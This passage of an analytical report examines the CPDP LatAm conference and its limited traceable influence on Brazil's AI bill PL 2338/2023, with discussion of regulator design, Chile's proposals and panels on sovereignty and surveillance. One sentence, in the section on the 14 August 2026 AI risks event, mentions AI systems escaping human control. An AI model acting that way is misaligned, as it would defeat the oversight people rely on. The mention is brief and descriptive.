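One remedy would be to require interoperability only where access to data is essential for competing or exercising a right. Possible areas include identity, payments, health care, urban transport and customers' transaction histories in highly concentrated markets. This wouldn't give the start-up more engineers, so it would have to be combined with public investment or limits on what the largest companies may do with the data.

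Rossini also proposed a formal arrangement among the ANPD, the competition authority CADE, two ministries and the regulators of particular industries, with written rules for passing on cases and settling conflicts. The model was the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Rossini further recommended letting regulators update technical standards without a new law each time, and providing steady funding. The proposals address ordinary problems such as a dispute over access to payment data, which could concern privacy, competition and banking at once and leave each regulator waiting for another to act.

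#### Venturini: must a country adopt AI at all?

Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales disagreed with the aim assumed in the government's plans. She argued that Latin American social movements have used the word "sovereignty" since the 1990s to mean that peoples should be able to choose their own policies and ways of producing things, while governments now use it to mean taking part in the digital economy. In her view, governments' AI and digital infrastructure projects leave countries dependent on foreign technology and also weaken data protection, because they rely on combining databases and reusing people's data for new purposes.

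Venturini cited Derechos Digitales studies suggesting that governments could read the legal exception for public policy broadly enough to reuse personal data in ways people may not expect. Someone who gives a health clinic their address, for example, may not expect another ministry to use it in a system for detecting benefit fraud. She warned that without further safeguards, such reuse could lead to discrimination and surveillance. She also objected that large data centres harm the environment where they are built.

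She concluded that people should be able to decide whether to adopt AI as well as how. In support, she cited a report by the UN Scientific Panel on AI as showing no scientific evidence that bringing AI into production had led to macroeconomic gains. This is one of the weaker parts of her case, because a lack of evidence for gains across a whole economy doesn't show that there are none, and the finding could soon be out of date because AI is changing so fast. Her point about consent doesn't depend on this finding, since even a profitable system can take decisions away from the people it affects.

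Of the panelists, Rauen and Venturini disagreed the most. Rauen treated the growth of the digital economy as a route to sovereignty, while Venturini thought that growth on the current terms could undermine it. Maciel's position was between theirs. She wanted Brazil to compete in AI but doubted that data centers would make it competitive. The published account doesn't show whether Rauen answered the objections.

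### Surveillance and violence against women

Two other panels in 2026 were to examine how AI can harm particular people. TEDIC announced that Jazmín Ruiz Díaz, who coordinates its work on gender and technology, would speak on both. The session on 12 August concerned gender-based violence that technology makes easier, and how AI and data processing contribute to it. In a typical case, a man would take a colleague's photographs from social media and use an image generator to make fake sexual pictures of her.

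Data protection law is relevant because the photographs are personal data, but it doesn't fit the case well. Much of it was designed for organisations that keep records, and the victim may not know who made the pictures. She needs a platform to remove them quickly, and perhaps a criminal investigation. TEDIC said the panel would discuss the difficulty of designing effective regulation, but did not commit in advance to a particular law.

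The panel on surveillance and technological dependence was closer to Venturini's argument. It was to discuss governments that give up sovereignty in the name of modernisation and use security to justify surveillance. TEDIC planned to present its research on secrecy in public procurement. If a government won't publish its contract for a face recognition system, residents may not know which company supplied it or what data the company can keep, and have little chance to object before the cameras are running.

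### The AI risks event of 14 August 2026

The day after the 2026 conference was set aside for a satellite event on AI risks, in partnership with the Data and AI Governance Coalition of the UN Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on internet policy. Belli was on both sides of the partnership. He was director of CTS-FGV, and the IGF's *Dynamic Coalition on Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance (DC-DAIG)* lists him and Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, as the coalition's two global chairs. The IGF's *DAIG Activity report 2024* (2024) records that the coalition had already met at CPDP LatAm in 2024, in a session called "AI from the Global Majority" that Belli moderated.

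The event's announcement, FGV's *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, lists cybersecurity weaknesses, amplified bias and "safety dilemmas in autonomous systems". Participants were to consider risk-based regulation, international standards and cooperation between governments and other groups. No programme, list of speakers or report of the day appears to be public.

It is therefore unclear how far the event dealt with risks from the most advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. The announcement mentions neither. "Autonomous systems" could include AI agents that act on their own for hours, but it could equally mean delivery robots and driverless cars. The coalition did choose a related subject for its own work that year, since the IGF's *DAIG Activity Report 2025* (2025) mentions a call for papers on "AI Safety and Security".

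The coalition's earlier work mostly concerned harms that are already happening. In *New book*, an email about the coalition's volume *AI from the Global Majority*, Belli highlighted the exploitation of workers in AI supply chains, discriminatory decisions and environmental damage. "Global majority" refers to the people of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the West, who make up most of the world's population.

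FGV's *AI Safety from the Global Majority* gives the agenda of another one-day event and shows how broadly the centre uses the word "safety". The page is undated and doesn't mention CPDP LatAm, although the title resembles the 2025 conference theme. The organisers wanted to challenge "Western-centric assumptions" about AI safety. They scheduled workshops on what safety means at iFood, at Mercado Livre and in Meta's Llama models, a talk on medicine, and a discussion of CTS-FGV's research into transparency in generative AI.

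The session closest to advanced AI was on assessing "systemic risk", a term that the EU's AI Act uses for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. The listed speakers came from the science ministry, Brazil's cybersecurity committee, a data centre company, an Argentine defence faculty and a law firm. They may have discussed such models, or systemic risk in the ordinary sense, such as the failure of a bank's or power grid's software. None of them came from a company that trains the most advanced models, though Meta had its own workshop right afterwards.

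## The conference and Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's Congress has been working on a general AI law for as long as CPDP LatAm has existed. The conference first met in July 2021, the same month the Chamber of Deputies fast-tracked an early AI bill. Congress dropped that bill and started again. The current bill, PL 2338/2023, has passed the Senate but was still pending in the Chamber in August 2026.

### How the bill developed

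The early bill, PL 21/2020, had only ten articles. It listed principles for AI but created no new rights or means of enforcement, and critics complained that the Chamber had rushed it through in September 2021. The Senate responded in early 2022 by appointing a commission of 18 jurists to write a replacement. Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026), in *The Rise of AI Authorities*, report that the commission worked for nine months. In 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced PL 2338, which was based on the commission's draft.

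The bill gives rights to people affected by AI and sets governance rules for the companies that develop or use it. As in the EU's AI Act, companies' duties depend on the level of risk. The bill would ban a few uses as "excessive risk", such as a government scoring citizens on their behaviour to decide which services they get, and would allow "high-risk" uses under stricter conditions. For example, a company that ranks job applicants with software would have to assess how the software might affect applicants' rights, while the operator of a spam filter would have far fewer duties.

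A National System of AI Regulation and Governance (SIA, from its Portuguese initials) would enforce the law. Regulators that already oversee an industry would also oversee its use of AI. The ANPD would coordinate them, and would make and enforce the rules where no such regulator exists. For example, the central bank would supervise an AI system that approves loans, while a shop that used AI to hire staff would probably answer to the ANPD.

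The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, five days after its temporary AI committee did. Four senators recorded their opposition, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). In the same vote, the Senate archived PL 21/2020. It sent the new bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, and a special committee there began work in May.

The committee's final report was due in December 2025, but the Chamber missed that date. On 9 June, Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reported that Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, had postponed the vote and wanted an agreement with the Senate first, which makes sense because the Senate has to consider any changes the Chamber makes. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his text (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA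 nesta semana*, 2026). A few days earlier, at a forum in Lisbon, he had called for a "living law", presumably meaning one that can change with the technology (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026).

By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August, when PB Agora published *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The vote could take place in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress, or it could fall to the deputies who take their seats in February 2027.

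### Learning from data protection

The conference's most direct contribution to the debate on AI legislation is an article in its 2022 special issue. In *AI Regulation in Brazil*, Belli, Gaspar and Curzi (2022) argued that Congress should learn from the country's experience with data protection. They addressed an earlier bill, PL 21/2020, because the current one did not yet exist.

Belli and his co-authors began with the Collingridge dilemma, a well-known problem in regulating technology. Legislators can still shape a technology early on, when they don't know what it will do, but by the time they know more, people and companies already depend on it. They thought Brazil was following an "anti-Collingridge logic" by legislating early, making little use of the information available, and producing rules too weak to have much effect.

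Their evidence came partly from Brazil's national AI strategy of 2021. The science ministry had received more than 900 contributions to a public consultation, but the strategy listed 73 actions without clear measures of success, a precise timetable or a budget. The committee in charge of carrying it out met behind closed doors, and the ANPD didn't appear until the fourth meeting. The three scholars asked to attend and got no reply.

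They also found that PL 21/2020 conflicted with the LGPD:

- **Discrimination.** The LGPD forbids anyone to process personal data for unlawful or abusive discrimination. The bill spoke only of mitigating the possibility that someone would use AI for this purpose.
- **Transparency.** The LGPD's right to an explanation covers any fully automated decision that affects someone's interests. The bill would have limited this kind of openness to systems that posed a considerable potential risk to fundamental rights.

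Another problem was the bill's liability rule, which would generally have required victims to prove that someone was at fault, except in consumer cases and public services. A rejected job applicant would have had to discover that software had turned her down, then show what had gone wrong and who was responsible. Belli and colleagues compared this to what Roman jurists called a *probatio diabolica*, a demand for impossible proof.

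Their broader lesson was that passing a law is only the start. The ANPD had recently grown from 36 to 72 people, but most were on loan from other parts of government and new to data protection. Only two or three had a technical background. According to a footnote, that last estimate came from an informal conversation with ANPD staff at CPDP LatAm in July 2022, a small example of the conference giving researchers information they might not have found elsewhere.

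#### Does the lesson hold up?

Events have mostly supported the article on enforcement. Saverino and colleagues note that in May 2025, nearly seven years after the LGPD passed, the ANPD was still summarising public comments on how to interpret the law's right to an explanation. That is a single right, and the AI bill would create many more duties, some of them technically harder to check.

The three scholars' objections to the text are less relevant now that PL 2338 includes much of what they said was missing, such as a coordinating authority, graded duties and new rights. They can't take credit for this, because their article adds detail to a campaign that was already well under way. A coalition of around 48 organisations had criticised PL 21/2020 in September 2021, and the Senate had appointed its jurists about five months before the 2022 conference.

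The lesson also leaves open the most difficult choice: whether Brazil should build up a regulator before it imposes duties on companies, or Congress should pass the law first and let the regulator develop afterwards, as happened with the LGPD. The ANPD's weakness in 2022 could support either option. In the consultation on the AI strategy, CTS-FGV had favoured a specialised, independent body with the power to review and license automated decision systems. The Senate instead added to the ANPD's work.

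Deputies are still debating how data protection law and AI law fit together. Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026) reports that the Chamber's science committee approved a separate bill, PL 6706/25, under which data protection rules would also apply to data used by AI systems. If the LGPD already covers personal data in such systems, as Belli and his co-authors argue, the bill may do little more than confirm this.

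### The ANPD or a new authority?

On 17 July 2024 a panel in Rio discussed who should supervise AI. Privacy Salon (2024) announced that the panel would consider whether Latin American countries should extend the work of their data protection authorities or create dedicated AI authorities, and would compare the supervisory models used in Europe. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) was to send a speaker, alongside the ANPD and participants from Brazil and Chile. The announcement doesn't give the participants' positions.

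Witnesses argued over the same choice at the Chamber's hearings in 2025. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça, 2025) summarises both sides. Supporters of using existing regulators, such as the ANPD and the telecoms agency Anatel, thought this would be cheaper, more efficient and legally safer. Opponents feared that it would overload those agencies and create overlapping powers.

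The ANPD, however, had argued against a separate AI regulator because their work would overlap. Both sides' arguments have merit. If a hospital bought software that looks for tumours in scans, a new AI authority and the ANPD might both investigate how the developer obtained the patients' scans. But if the ANPD supervised the software alone, it would also have to judge whether the software misses tumours, which is a question for health regulators and has little to do with privacy.

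SIA is meant to avoid this by leaving the medical question to the health regulator and coordination to the ANPD. I think this is better than either of the simpler options, at least for a country that already has capable industry regulators. But the regulators still have to agree with one another. Saverino and colleagues expect conflicting decisions, heavy bureaucracy and legal uncertainty, based on the EU's experience of enforcing data protection law through many national authorities.

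They also suggest that Brazil may need a constitutional amendment before the ANPD can regulate AI, since the 2022 amendment on federal powers covered only data protection. This objection is weaker because it rests on an analogy with an older dispute over the ANPD, and they say in a footnote that there is little or no scholarship on that dispute.

#### Chile's answer

Chile's first proposal, a bill from April 2023, was more drastic. It would have barred anyone from developing, selling or using an AI system without permission from a new national commission. Read literally, it would have required even a bakery to get approval for software that predicts bread sales.

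The government's bill of May 2024, which Congress has since merged with the earlier one, is much lighter. A council of experts would advise the science ministry, and Chile's new data protection agency would enforce the law. But the agency was not due to start work until October 2026, and its mandate doesn't prepare it to judge product safety. Chile could therefore have a law before it has a regulator ready to apply it, as Brazil did with the LGPD.

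Saverino and colleagues recommend that large economies, in which they include Brazil, Argentina and Chile, give their data protection authorities more powers and add a way to coordinate regulators. They recommend that medium-sized countries set up a specialised authority to coordinate AI policy. They call SIA the most sophisticated template for the first approach, which is hard to reconcile with their pessimistic forecast for its enforcement. They also doubt that Chile's agency is ready, so it is unclear why Chile should follow the advice for large economies.

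#### Did the article come out of the panel?

The article closely resembles the panel, whose title ended with "Emerging AI Authorities?". Both addressed the same question, using Brazil and Chile as cases. All three authors work at VUB, which was to send a speaker. One of them, Pablo Trigo Kramcsák, had published in the conference's 2022 special issue. The journal received the manuscript in April 2025, nine months after the panel.

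This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the panel led to the article. The researchers may already have been working on the subject and helped shape the panel around it. Their contribution statement describes the article as joint work by all three and doesn't mention the conference.

### The closing plenary: implementation first

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, speakers at the 2024 closing plenary said the AI bill provided a strong framework for regulating and monitoring AI. They added that active implementation would matter most, whatever amendments followed. Belli and his co-authors had made a similar argument two years earlier about a different bill, which they viewed less favourably.

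The bill was still unfinished when speakers praised it. On 9 July, about a week before the conference, the Senate committee had postponed its decision. Senators later proposed more than 50 further amendments in committee and another 45 on the floor. The think tank didn't report which speakers praised the bill or whether anyone disagreed, so its account is weak evidence of a consensus.

I would also be wary of treating implementation as more important than the bill's text. Even a well-funded regulator can't enforce a duty that Congress has deleted. If the final law let companies decide, unchecked, whether their systems were high-risk, even an excellent ANPD would have less to enforce.

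### What influence can be traced

CPDP LatAm clearly gave people a place to debate AI regulation. No change in the bill's text can be traced to it, though.

The conference's 2024 panel on the ANPD's role was not the source of the arrangement the Senate approved five months later. The Senate rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, had already made the ANPD the coordinator in his text of June 2024, a month before the panel met. The ANPD had also argued its own case and could reach senators without the conference.

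There is better evidence of an effect on expert opinion, although it is still modest. Saverino and colleagues cite the article by Belli and his co-authors, so a conference paper from 2022 was still part of the academic debate in 2026. But they cite it while discussing PL 2338, for the claim that Brazil's proposed framework "contradicts several existing legal provisions". The original criticism concerned PL 21/2020, so a reader could easily think the 2022 article had found these conflicts in the current bill.

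Some of the same people took part in both the conference and the work on the bill:

| Person | At CPDP LatAm | In Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Danilo Doneda | A founder, according to two colleagues; moderated a panel in 2022 | Member of the Senate's commission of jurists, 2022 |
| Laura Schertel Mendes | Announced as a speaker, 2021 | Member of the same commission; Chamber hearing, 10 June 2025 |
| Nina da Hora | Announced for the anniversary event, 2023 | Chamber hearing, 17 June 2025 |
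| Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior, president of the ANPD | Announced for the opening plenary, 2024 | Chamber hearing, 6 August 2025 |
| Cristiane Rauen, industry ministry | Panellist, 2026 | Chamber hearing, 12 August 2025 |

Doneda is the most important link between the conference and the bill, because he was helping to draft the bill in the same year as his panel on trade secrets. He may well have carried ideas between the two. But he and Mendes had both worked on the LGPD, and that expertise is enough to explain why the Senate and the conference each wanted them. Rauen's panel in Rio could not have influenced what she told the deputies, because she had spoken to them a year earlier.

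#### The formal channels

People who wanted to change the bill had more direct ways to try. The Chamber's special committee held 12 hearings between May and September 2025, 11 of them with outside speakers. Rodrigues and colleagues calculated each sector's share of the speakers:

| Sector | Share |
|---|---|
| Private sector | 33.1% |
| Government | 27.7% |
| Civil society | 21.6% |
| Academic and technical community | 15% |

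The figures are approximate averages of the percentages for each hearing, and the last should be nearer 18% based on the report's own tables. The three researchers also work for Data Privacy Brasil, whose director, Bruno Bioni, was one of the speakers. The companies' lead is still clear, and it is larger on some subjects. At the hearing on competitiveness, four of the six speakers came from the private sector and none from universities or civil society.

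None of the speakers is listed under FGV's name. Nor are any of the five who spoke at the Senate committee's hearing on self-regulation on 4 September 2024, seven weeks after that year's conference. Those five included representatives of a US technology industry group and Brazil's national confederation of industry. FGV's researchers may still have sent written comments or spoken to legislators privately.

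The hearing on 6 August 2025 covered much the same subject as the 2024 panel in Rio, the governance of AI, but no academics took part. The ANPD's president spoke alongside officials from the central bank, Anatel and the justice ministry, and representatives of banks and insurers. The Rio panel had drawn on three universities, so it probably offered a better comparison with Europe and Chile, but the deputies at the hearing could change the bill.

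A citation of a conference paper in a rapporteur's opinion, or in a senator's written reasons for an amendment, would be much stronger evidence of influence than a hearing, since deputies can listen and change nothing. The Senate's log of the bill doesn't settle the question, because it lists the number and sponsor of each amendment but not where the idea came from.
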